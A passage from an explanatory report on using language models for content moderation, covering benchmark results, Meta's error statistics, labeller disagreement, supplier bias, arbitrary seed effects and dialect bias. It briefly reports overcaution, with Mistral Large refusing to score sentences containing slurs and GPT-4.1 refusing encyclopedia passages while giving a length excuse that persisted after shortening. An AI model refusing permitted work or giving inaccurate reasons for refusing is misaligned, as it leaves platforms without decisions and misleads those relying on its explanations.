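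Mazzoni and Failla avoided part of this problem by also measuring how well a system ranks harmful posts above harmless ones, which does not depend on a threshold. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Jev was competitive with specialised systems on several benchmarks, and its confidence could help select posts for human review. But its confidence was not consistently calibrated, so a platform could not safely use it directly in a cost formula.

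### Rules, examples and guard models

Detailed rules raised F1 on random posts by up to 25%, mostly by stopping models from flagging too much. The short definition of "rude" covers "crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". Under that definition, a model could reasonably flag someone for swearing about a late train. The detailed rules allow crude language aimed at a situation or an object rather than a person.

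The models kept 95–96% of their labels when the level of detail changed. On 1,000 random posts, a 4% change would still mean 40 different labels, which is more than the number of posts that broke the rules.

Gemini's F1 was 0.59 with past decisions as examples and 0.60 with the full policy. For other models, F1 scores were also similar, but the kind of error changed. With examples, GPT-5.6's recall rose from 0.58 to 0.88, while its precision fell from 0.31 to 0.27. Its F1 rose only from 0.41 to 0.42, but it flagged 7.8% of random posts, nearly three times the share that the researchers judged unsafe.

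The models did best when the examples were typical posts from each category, and worse when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the post under review. Thomas and colleagues, however, had found similar examples helpful in their study at Google. The difference is probably because Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten examples for every label, so a blunt but harmless post would come with ten similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude. The models did overuse that label. The examples also used Bluesky's labels, while the researchers scored the results against their own, so a model that copied Bluesky perfectly would have been marked wrong wherever the two disagreed.

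Examples slow the model down and raise the bill because it has to process them, including their images, again for every new post. Gemma handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples. Keeping up with Bluesky's average traffic in 2025 would have taken around 53 machines running continuously with the full policy, or about 260 with examples. Examples also made the commercial models about three times as expensive. Labelling the 4,000 posts with Gemini and the full policy cost about $49. At that price, checking all 1.14 billion posts would cost about $14 million, before any discount.

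Guard models did badly. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy raised its F1 on random posts only from 0.14 to 0.24, well below the score of the general model it was built on. A lower threshold would not have solved the problem, because Llama Guard was making both kinds of error. With its own list of harms, it flagged 15% of the safe posts, which came from bodies such as universities and news organisations, and caught only 53% of the violations among the moderated posts.

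Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept different policies, caught 96% of the violations in the random set but flagged 34% of all the posts. The setup may have contributed to the high flag rate. Shieldstral scored each post on ten separate questions, one per label, and a score of 0.5 on any of them was enough to flag the post, so an acceptable post could be wrongly flagged in ten ways. A platform would probably choose stricter thresholds, so Shieldstral's result is weaker evidence against guard models than Llama Guard's.

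### Meta's error figures

Meta has far more data than outside researchers, but its figures require just as much care. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Because 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, even a rate well below 0.1% can mean tens of millions of mistakes. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, a combined total of about 570,000 a day.

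Meta also reported that about one in ten removals was a mistake. This is consistent with the 0.1% figure, which divides the same errors by all posts rather than by removals alone.

Dividing wrongful removals by all content makes the error rate look small because most posts are things like holiday photos and birthday greetings, which no moderation system is likely to remove. If people posted twice as many of these, the rate would roughly halve, even though just as many users would lose posts unfairly. The rate also leaves out missed violations, so a company that removed nothing would have an error rate of zero.

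Dividing by removals is more informative, but the average mostly reflects whatever Meta removes most often. Meta's *False Positive Volume* acknowledges this, giving spam as an example of a high-volume category. In early 2025 Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam but only 3.4 million pieces of content for hateful conduct, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. If 95% of the spam removals were right, the combined precision would be 95.0% if every hateful conduct removal was also right and 94.1% if every one was wrong. The combined figure would therefore tell a user almost nothing about how well Facebook handles arguments about race or religion.

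Meta accounts for this in its count of mistakes by measuring precision separately for smaller parts of the platform, multiplying each result by the number of removals there, and adding up the totals. That gives a better count, but a single total still does not show where the mistakes occur. Averages over time can likewise hide a short rise in mistakes. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period", but Meta otherwise described its rate of mistakes that quarter as consistent.

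The number of mistakes also falls when a platform enforces its rules less. If Meta halves its removals and 10% of them are still wrong, it halves its wrongful removals without becoming more accurate. In early 2025 Meta announced that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, its removals of spam on Facebook fell by half from 730 million, and its removals for hateful conduct reached their lowest level since 2018. SMEX, a Beirut digital rights organisation, argued that the improvement was partly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. Meta's later precision figures are better evidence of accuracy, because making fewer removals raises precision only if the company drops the more doubtful ones, as it does when it raises its thresholds.

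Meta's evidence on missed violations is mixed. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content became more common over the same months, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Meta was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence at about this time, so the new method could explain part of either change.

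### Better than which humans?

Meta's main argument for replacing human reviewers is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average and find 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and Meta has not given the human error rate behind them, so they don't show whether the systems are excellent or poor. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, then on one natural reading the AI would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrongful ones, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. If the humans had been wrong 400 times instead, the AI would still be wrong 348 times.

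Meta has also not said which humans its AI beat by 13%. They may have been the "most experienced reviewers" with whom it compares each system before deployment. When the AI and a reviewer disagree, somebody has to decide which of them is wrong. If senior staff supply the reference labels, "better than humans" may mean that the AI agrees with senior staff more often than ordinary reviewers do. That would be useful to Meta, which wants to enforce its rules consistently, but it would not show that the AI is better at recognising what users would consider hateful or threatening.

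An average can also hide large differences between policies. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. With an overall improvement of 13%, the systems could still do little better than people in other areas, or worse.

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. They also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff. One employee called the situation "really a mess" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anybody who could correct a mistake.

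Outside monitors reported a surge in restrictions on Facebook and Instagram accounts around political events in Brazil, the European Union, Turkey and the United States. One of them, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 (about 18 a month) and 657 in the first half of 2026 (about 110 a month), according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

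Meta called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless". The company told the Guardian that everyone is subject to the same rules and can appeal, and it cited the 13% and 10% figures as its latest test results. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June, as heise reported at the time.

The employees and the company could both be right. A system can make fewer mistakes overall but more of them in Turkish political satire, and it can make them faster than a smaller staff can correct them. The employees can describe what goes wrong but not how often. Repro Uncensored has counts, but 657 takedowns are too few to estimate an error rate for platforms of this size, and the total may have risen partly because more people knew where to report a lost account. The count also doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken a rule. Only Meta has the data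 to settle the question. It could publish precision and recall for human and AI decisions separately, by policy and language, on posts that people outside the company had labelled.

### When the people who label the posts disagree

Outside labellers would not remove the problem of whose standard to use, since people who apply the same policy often reach different answers. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

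κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Majumdar and colleagues report 0.813 for ModerationBench, a value researchers usually consider high. Their two labellers initially disagreed on 314 of the 4,000 posts, so they agreed on 92.2%. With about 30% of posts unsafe, they would have agreed on roughly 57.8% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.81.

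The labellers agreed less strongly on the random posts. They disagreed on 31 of them, more than the 27 they eventually judged unsafe. They still agreed on 96.9%, but two people who each flagged 27 posts at random would agree on about 94.7%, so kappa is only about 0.41. Much of the high overall agreement comes from the other sets, including the safe posts, on which the labellers never disagreed.

The researchers' disagreements over the labels limit how finely anyone can rank the models. Gemini's decisions differed from the final labels on about 24 random posts, fewer than the 31 on which the two researchers had initially disagreed. They settled 21 of those by discussion and left ten to the third researcher. If the researchers had labeled a few of those 31 posts differently, the models' scores would have changed noticeably.

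Most of the human disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, and the models had similar trouble. Gemma and Qwen usually chose the same label, but when they differed they tended to cite different parts of the policy. The researchers had divided the policy into 177 rules and asked each model to quote the ones behind its decision. When the models agreed on a label, they mostly cited the same rules often, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.58 when they disagreed. Each model cited only about half of the rules across the whole set.

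One post was a crude sexual insult aimed at Christ and then at the reader. Gemma labelled it intolerant because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it rude because of the language. In other cases, Gemma flagged the post and quoted the definition of rudeness, while Qwen did not flag it and quoted an exception. The models supplied these quotations after deciding, so the quoted passages may not have caused the decisions. But they show that a model can quote the same policy to support either answer.

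Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. The kappa for their agreement with each other was 0.27. Where one model had chosen "rude" and the other "safe", the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. A more accurate model would not resolve such cases, because the people judging its accuracy do not agree on the answer.

Test designers usually settle disagreements between labellers by vote. ModerationBench had its third author settle them, and Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which two people may label a sample and a third breaks any tie. The final label doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose five people label each of 100 posts and every vote is three to two. A model that always matches the majority scores 100%, although it agrees with the average labeller only 60% of the time. If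 the same two people are outvoted on every post, perhaps because they belong to the group under attack, the model still scores 100% despite being wrong every time by their standards.

Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their system learns from individual annotators' labels to predict how each annotator would judge a new post. The operator decides who should sit on a simulated jury. For abuse aimed at women, for example, the operator might require that half of the jurors be women who have experienced online harassment. The system then selects matching annotators, combines their predicted verdicts, and can show the operator who dissented. When the researchers asked people with moderation experience to design juries, the resulting juries were more diverse than the dataset's usual majority and changed 14% of the decisions.

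Jury learning suits questions of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic, better than questions about what a written policy says. If a policy expressly allows people to quote slurs in order to condemn them, a juror who would remove every slur is applying a different rule, and a platform has good reason to overrule that juror. But the policy often does not give a clear answer for the posts that people dispute most, and it is hard to tell a mistake from a different view of what is rude. A model also has to predict the jurors' verdicts, and it may do this poorly for small groups if few of their members labelled the training data. The operator still chooses whose views count, although jury learning makes that choice visible.

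## Whose judgment does the model bring to the rule?

No rule can list every case, so whoever applies one has to use judgment. Suppose a platform bans posts that glorify violence, with an exception for newsworthy images. A man posts a photograph from 1944 of his grandfather standing over a dead soldier, with the caption "my hero". The caption praises the grandfather, but it may or may not praise the killing. The photograph might be newsworthy on the anniversary of a battle but not in an ordinary week. The platform could add that praising a person counts as glorification only if the post "celebrates" a violent act, but someone would still have to decide what counts as celebrating. A ban on "degrading" posts likewise requires someone to decide what counts as degrading.

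Human moderators interpret the words in a rule using their training, their experience and their sense of how people use those words, while a language model relies on the text it learned from, the further training its supplier gave it and any instructions the supplier ranks above the platform's. The model may also have learned from examples that the platform's staff labelled, which are the only one of these influences that the platform fully controls.

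### Where the model's judgment comes from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, so it learns what "degrading" means from how the writers of that text used the word. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, who found that models acquire measurable political leanings at this stage. These leanings affected how the models later treated different groups, and more training of the same kind could shift the leanings. People who label posts are biased too, but *xList-Hate* (2026) traces their biases to their backgrounds and the groups they belong to, and a model's to its training data and its supplier's aims.

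Suppliers pursue those aims in a second stage, safety training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and prefer certain kinds of answer. The company rules behind this training can change with politics. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that in February 2025, shortly after a new US administration took office, OpenAI announced a change to prioritise "intellectual freedom". China requires AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values". Such rules govern a chatbot's own output, but a platform may use the same model to judge its users' writing.

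Removing the safety training would not produce a neutral judge. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that heavily safety-trained models judged hate speech correctly 69.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for "uncensored" models. The study used models as their suppliers release them, so differences other than safety training may account for part of the gap. Both kinds had trouble with irony and were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable.

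The supplier's own instructions can also affect a decision. They rank above the platform's in what Neumann and colleagues call a "prompt stack". For example, a supplier's instruction to avoid taking sides on political questions might make a model less likely to enforce a platform's rule on election lies. A platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids these instructions, though the model still has whatever the supplier trained into it.

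Labelled examples give the platform its best chance to impose its own reading of the rule. At Meta, policy staff label the first few hundred, and a few dozen well-chosen examples can be enough to train a model. Labels matter even when the platform only writes a prompt. Palla and colleagues note that developers often check a prompt by comparing the model's decisions with human ones. If the policy team labels the grandfather's photograph acceptable, that label may do more to define "glorify" than anything in the published rule.

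### The same sentences in seven systems

Researchers can isolate what a model contributes by giving different models the same content. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems this way. Two were moderation endpoints (online services that score text for various harms) from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Four were general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The last was Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores text for toxicity.

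Fasching and Lelkes assembled hateful sentences from interchangeable parts. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of more than 50 hateful phrases. Most also encouraged hostility or called for action against the group. This produced 958,500 sentences, and smaller sets of positive and neutral ones brought the total to over 1.3 million. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see which one each model would apply.

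Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some systems were stricter than others overall, but they also differed over which targets made a sentence hateful. These are the averages for identical sentences about two groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
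| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest score in the first column and the second highest in the second. A platform could not correct for that by moving one threshold up or down.

The positive sentences show more clearly that the systems apply different standards for hate speech. Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. For sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people" with a racist term for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude treated the slur as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while OpenAI's endpoint seemed to go by the overall sentiment. A rule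 that bans "hate speech" without defining it can be read either way, so the platform's choice of supplier would determine which reading it got.

These gaps in scores do not translate directly into different decisions. OpenAI's endpoint appears to flag text from about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that both scored at 0.5. The test sentences were artificial and all in English, and the suppliers have since released newer models. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, probably because of its safety training, so a platform using it would have no decision on some of the posts it most needs to check. The study also does not show which system comes closest to what people consider hateful. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, says they are now making that comparison.

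A platform would normally give the model a policy, which probably narrows the differences between models. Majumdar and colleagues gave newer models Bluesky's full policy and real posts. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma and Qwen scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, adjusts for chance. That probably means they chose the same label for about four posts in five. They agreed more often on the other sets of posts.

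In some of the remaining disagreements, one model's answer was better. Qwen tended to label posts "porn" that Gemma labelled "sexual", and the human judges preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of those cases. A clearer definition or a few examples might resolve disagreements like this, but probably not those over rudeness.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same small language model 40 times to detect toxic text. They used the same data each time and changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a widely used model, then compared how they classified the same posts.

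They measured disagreement in two ways:

arbitrariness = share of posts on which at least two versions disagree

pairwise disagreement = share of all pairs of versions that disagree about a post, averaged over posts

Arbitrariness was 34.2%, so about a third of the posts would have received a different verdict from at least one other version. It was 23.9% for a second model, for which 16 of 20 versions were accurate enough to keep. These figures partly reflect the number of versions, since one differing verdict among 35 is enough for a post to count as arbitrary. Pairwise disagreement, which does not have this problem, was 8.3% for the first model and 6.9% for the second.

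Together, the two measures imply that about five of the 35 versions disagreed with the other 30 on a typical disputed post. On the disputed posts, an average of about 24% of pairs disagreed (8.3% divided by 34.2%). If a share q of the versions calls a post toxic, then about 2q(1 − q) of the pairs disagree, so 24% corresponds to a q of about 0.14 or 0.86.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a system to a judge who sometimes flips a coin. The coin is heavily weighted, but they object whatever the odds. Nobody picked the random seed for a reason that could justify removing a post, and a user who sees only one model's verdict cannot tell that an equally good model would have decided differently. A platform could train several versions and take a majority vote. That would make most decisions more stable, though not necessarily more correct, and would cost more to run.

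The researchers took some of their test posts from collections designed to defeat automated systems. The best publicly available model was right only 58% of the time on one of these collections, so the rate of conflict is probably lower on ordinary posts. But difficulty does not explain all of the conflict, because the versions sometimes disagreed about posts on which human labellers had been unanimous.

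A platform that uses policy-as-prompt does not train the model, so it does not need to worry about the training seed. But the wording of the policy can have the same effect. Palla and colleagues found that a model labeled some requests differently under two versions of a policy, even though its accuracy was nearly the same with both.

### Political leanings in the prompt

Political bias can be just as hard to spot from a model's accuracy. Civelli and colleagues had six open-weight models answer a political questionnaire while impersonating each of 200,000 imaginary people, based on short descriptions. They then selected the most politically extreme personas for moderation tasks.

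The personas barely changed average accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% with one. But the personas did change how many statements the models flagged. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 36.7% of a set of 10,000 statements as hate speech when playing left-wing libertarians and 31.5% when playing right-wing authoritarians, a difference of about 520 statements.

The effect was larger when the posts themselves were about politics. The researchers used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human labellers had marked as hateful. The table gives the share that each model caught:

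| Target of the post | 8B model, left persona | 8B model, right persona | 70B model, left persona | 70B model, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With a left-wing persona, the small Llama model flagged more content of every kind. The large Llama model favored its persona's side: with right-wing personas, it caught 76% of the attacks on right-wingers but only 41% of those on left-wingers. Qwen2.5-32B showed a milder version of the same pattern, so more capable models may favor their persona's side more strongly, although three text models are too few to establish a trend.

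The experiment shows that a sentence or two in the prompt can bias enforcement without lowering the headline accuracy. An auditor would have to compare matched posts about opposing groups to find this bias. The experiment does not show that these models lean left or right without a persona, and a platform is unlikely to ask its moderation system to impersonate an extremist. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that safety-trained models resisted political personas better than uncensored ones. This resistance protects a platform from a careless or partisan prompt, but it may also make the supplier's own leanings harder to shift.

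### When the model changes and the rule does not

A supplier can replace a model without the platform changing its policy. Dai and colleagues built a system, AI Watchman, to detect such changes from outside. It mostly measures refusals by chatbots, not the moderation of users' posts. Every two weeks it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat passages from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and records which requests they refuse. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week, which is closer to what a platform does when it checks a post.

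Refusals were rare, as expected for encyclopedia articles, ranging from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. But in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more content related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing content on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers note that the second change coincided with a Texas bill on mailed abortion pills, but the timing alone does not show that the bill caused the change.

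Some of the refusals had little to do with the subject. In the first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals, and it sometimes gave that reason again after the researchers had shortened the passage. A rise in refusals on one topic is therefore worth investigating, but it is not yet proof of a new policy. A model could also refuse to repeat an article about abortion and still judge users' posts about abortion exactly as before.

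The study's evidence about version names is more directly relevant to moderation. OpenAI calls its endpoint "omni-moderation-latest", and DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to a particular version of its model in the summer of 2025. A platform that uses such a name gets whatever model the supplier currently assigns to it. Dai and colleagues had to date an older version of OpenAI's endpoint by running it on the same text as an earlier study and checking that the results matched.

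Suppose a platform's supplier replaces its model with an equally accurate one, and the two disagree on 8.3% of posts, like an average pair in the experiment by Gomez and colleagues. Out of 1,000 posts, 83 would get a different decision. About half of those decisions would change from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, so around 41 posts would be newly misjudged with no change in the platform's rule or overall accuracy. If the new model also gives systematically higher scores, the platform will remove more posts at the same threshold.

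A platform can guard against this by rerunning a fixed set of past posts after each update and examining every decision that changes. It can also run its own copy of an open-weight model, which stays the same until the platform replaces it. But a frozen model will gradually fall behind as slang and insults change.

### Can a written prompt govern a model?

Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy cannot control the model by itself. They expect problems such as cost and weak performance outside English to shrink as models improve, but they think the problem of control would remain because the policy would still compete with the supplier's instructions and with posts written to manipulate the model.

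The second part of their argument concerns communities that govern themselves, such as those run by volunteer moderators. These moderators write rules, argue about difficult cases and revise the rules as their community changes. If a model takes over the difficult cases, the volunteers get less practice judging them and have less to learn from when they next revise the rules. When the model misreads a rule, the easiest remedy is to reword the rule until the model applies it correctly. Neumann and colleagues fear that after enough rewording, a community's guidelines would consist of whatever the current model can apply, and would change again with the next model. They also point out that a model learns from past language, while a community's norms depend on how its members use words now.

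Palla and colleagues foresee something similar on commercial platforms, where policy writers may come to favour rules that a model can process over rules that depend on context. They compare this to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose standard guidelines made American local stations more alike.

Neither paper measures how often this happens, but there are signs of it. Google's researchers broadened some of their clauses for a trial on live content, and OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid "usually" and "generally". Avoiding such words may improve a rule, since wording that is clearer to a model may also be clearer to users. But "usually" can also accurately describe how a community wants to treat, say, jokes between friends. The risk is greatest when the prompt comes to differ from the published rule, because users then cannot know which rule they are expected to follow.

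Detailed rules still made a large difference on Bluesky, and when Palla and colleagues gradually added facts and examples to their own policy, average accuracy rose, although some categories gained more than others. A good prompt therefore changes a model's overall behaviour a great deal without settling every individual case. How serious this limitation is depends on the stakes. A forum that wants fewer off-topic posts can tolerate a few odd decisions, but one that bans members for life over a single post probably should not.

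No handbook guarantees how human moderators will behave either, so the strongest part of Neumann and colleagues' case may be about responsibility. A moderator can explain a decision, defend it and be persuaded to change the rule, while a model cannot be held to account for what it decides. That is a reason to use models only as assistants, however accurate they become.

### One supplier's judgment on many platforms

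A model's biases and quirks do less damage if other platforms use different models. Suppose an acceptable post has a 10% chance of removal on each of five platforms. If the platforms judge it independently, all five will remove it one time in 100,000. If they all use the same model with the same prompt and threshold, all five will remove it one time in ten, leaving its author unable to keep it up on any of them. Real platforms fall in between, since they have different rules but hire similar people and copy one another's policies. Gomez and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system that gains this kind of control over what people can say.

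A supplier's approach can carry over from one of its products to another. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, Mistral's two systems gave the two highest average scores, so a platform that switched between them would still have received unusually strict scores. Suppliers can also withdraw a product. Several prominent platforms used Perspective, and *Policy Over Purpose* describes its deprecation as part of a wider move to generative models. Any platform that depended on it has to find a replacement, which may define toxicity differently.

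Defenders of automation can reply that human reviewers also had their own norms and varied more. There is good evidence that human reviewers disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation decisions from 24 Reddit communities over five years, all from before the release of ChatGPT. About one in seven decisions belonged to a case in which moderators had taken opposing actions. However, nearly half of these disputes involved a bot, and cases disputed only among humans accounted for about 7% of all decisions. The communities were mostly political or controversial, which probably raised the rate, but the records show a disagreement only if a second moderator acts on the case, so they may miss many others.

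Disputes among human moderators may have helped the teams correct beginners' mistakes. When one moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 days' more experience. Alipour and colleagues also tested language models on a sample of 24,000 cases and found that the models did worse on the disputed ones. Replacing the moderators with a single model would have ended the visible disagreements without resolving the questions behind them.

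A single model's mistakes may be easier to find and correct than those of a thousand reviewers, because testers can repeat the same test as often as they need. But if one reviewer has an odd idea of what counts as degrading, another reviewer may well disagree, whereas two copies of the same model will probably share the same odd idea.

Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce these differences. A platform could run two models from different suppliers and send a post to a human reviewer whenever the models disagree. On Bluesky, the cases that divided Gemma and Qwen often divided the human judges too, so this would help reviewers focus on posts that need discussion. It would miss mistakes that both models make, and models trained on much of the same web text may share many of them.

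## Are all languages and groups held to the same standard?

A platform can apply the same rule to everyone and still make more mistakes about some people than about others. It may remove a harmless post because the dialect or a reclaimed slur looks like abuse, or because the post names a group that abusers often attack. It may also leave abuse up because the abuser used a local code word or wrote in a language the model handles poorly. Some communities experience both kinds of mistake.

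### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

The best-known evidence comes from studies of earlier classifiers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined several widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for toxicity. Tweets with features of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, were more likely to be labelled toxic, and models trained on the collections learned the pattern. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect or by people who identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets it tested.

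Part of the problem came from the human labellers. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in.

Language models still handle African American English poorly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on text in the dialect. The models were more likely to continue the text in standard American English, and this bias was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody". The study didn't test moderation, so it doesn't show how often such models would flag the dialect as abuse.

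Models differ in how they treat reclaimed slurs, and their decisions also depend on the information they have about the speaker. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* tested how the decisions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, changed with the information it was given about a post and its author. GPT-4o's decisions matched human judgments about when members of a marginalised group may use a slur, and extra prompting made it more sensitive to context. Guard models have done worse. WildGuard, as described earlier, flagged every reclaimed slur in one test. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of them.

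GPT-4o had clues about the author's identity. A platform often has none, and an abuser can claim to belong to any group.

### When naming a group triggers a flag

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services that websites use to score text for hate or toxicity. The services came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. The researchers sent them about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four English-language datasets.

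One experiment replaced the name of a minority in each sentence with that of the corresponding majority, leaving everything else unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences containing "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than the majority versions. With a threshold of 0.5, that difference would turn an acceptable score of 0.3 into a flagged 0.54. The differences were smaller for most groups, and terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

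This is probably because training data often mentions these groups in the context of abuse. In HateXplain, one of the four datasets, 85% of the sentences with neutral words for minorities had a hate label. A model trained on such data can do well by treating the word itself as a sign of hate.

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 wrongful flags from across the services and estimated which words had caused them. Of the codes they assigned to Microsoft's errors, 27% were for neutral sentences in which only the group's name seemed to have triggered the flag, compared with 6% for Perspective.

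Models can also misjudge religious phrases. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts on detecting harmful content in languages with little training data for *Think Outside the Data*. One who worked at Meta said that Western news mostly reports the phrase "Allahu Akbar" in connection with terrorism, so models trained on that news learn the association, although people also use the phrase to express everyday joy and sorrow. The Oversight Board has advised Meta on a similar problem with "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr".

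### Abuse without the usual words

A system that relies on particular words will also miss abuse that avoids them. The table compares the five services on two of the audit's datasets. HateXplain consists mostly of explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

| Service | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hate missed, HateXplain | Harmless posts flagged, SBIC | Hate missed, SBIC |
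|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

All five services missed a larger share of implied hate than of explicit hate. OpenAI's missed 9% of the hateful posts in HateXplain and 53% of those in SBIC. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made some services more likely to let a hateful sentence through.

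The audit is more than two years old, and the companies may have changed their services since. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because when the researchers reread a sample of the "missed" hate, they thought roughly one in ten sentences was not hateful. But the audit gives a lasting reason to be wary of a supplier's own test results. Jigsaw reported near-perfect scores for Perspective, and the researchers found a similar score on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but Perspective did much worse on the other three datasets.

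Coded abuse is even harder to detect when the code is local. A researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people in India use "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. The researcher's team included activists and survivors of harassment, who helped to label such terms. Codes also change. During the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people used "madoadoa", Swahili for "spots", to spread hatred. By the 2022 election, they had adopted "sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. Learning the first word would not have helped a model detect the second.

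Memes are also hard to moderate because the insult may appear only when the reader combines the picture with the caption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that models often interpret irony and sarcasm literally. Training on local examples can help. In *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context*, Cao, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 112,000 memes and reached about 81% accuracy. But GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, labelled the memes, so the small model learned an American company's view of what offends people in Singapore.

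### Eleven languages, two kinds of error

Comparisons between languages are misleading if they count only one kind of error. Sabadin and colleagues measured both missed hate and harmless text wrongly flagged as hate in eleven languages, using sentences that native speakers had written or checked. In each language, about 140 sentences were hateful but contained no slur, swear word or explicit insult. Several hundred others were harmless but resembled hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. The table shows some results for the two largest of the five systems they tested, both guard models. The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, which is how many people type Hindi online.

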